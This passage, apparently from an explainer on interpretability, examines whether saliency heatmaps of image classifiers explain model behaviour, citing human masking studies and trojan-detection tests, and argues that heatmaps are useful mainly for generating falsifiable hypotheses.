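People can easily mistake a recognisable picture for an explanation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt warn that a striking image can give a strong sense of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They add that the edges in many gradient maps attract people's attention, which helps the maps look sensible.

Even for people, recognising an object from part of a picture is weak evidence about how they recognise it in the whole picture. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) showed people photographs with everything but the object removed. The participants were right 93% of the time, but the pictures they found hard were often not the ones they had found hard when the background was visible (a consistency of 0.38). Masks made from patches that had helped people answer correctly lowered accuracy to 83% but raised consistency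 to 0.56.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

A heatmap can be useful even if it proves nothing by itself. Morcos and Leavitt, who are otherwise critical of heatmaps, point out that a method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. The best example is the source tag on the horse photographs. A heatmap led researchers to this cue, which nobody had noticed, and editing the pictures then confirmed that the classifier used it.

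A hypothesis about what the network uses has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The network looks at the background" is too vague. A better hypothesis is that replacing the snow in a photograph of a husky with grass lowers the score for "wolf" more than replacing an equally large part of the picture elsewhere. To check a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heatmaps of images that contain it, for the class associated with the cue. Heatmaps of images without the cue are unlikely to reveal it, and even heatmaps of images with it were unreliable when the cue was a blurred background.

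The defence also depends on heatmaps suggesting good hypotheses more often than methods that take less effort, which is less certain. In the trojan tests, occlusion was the only method whose heatmaps consistently matched the planted patch better than a blank map did. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and co-workers, in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.
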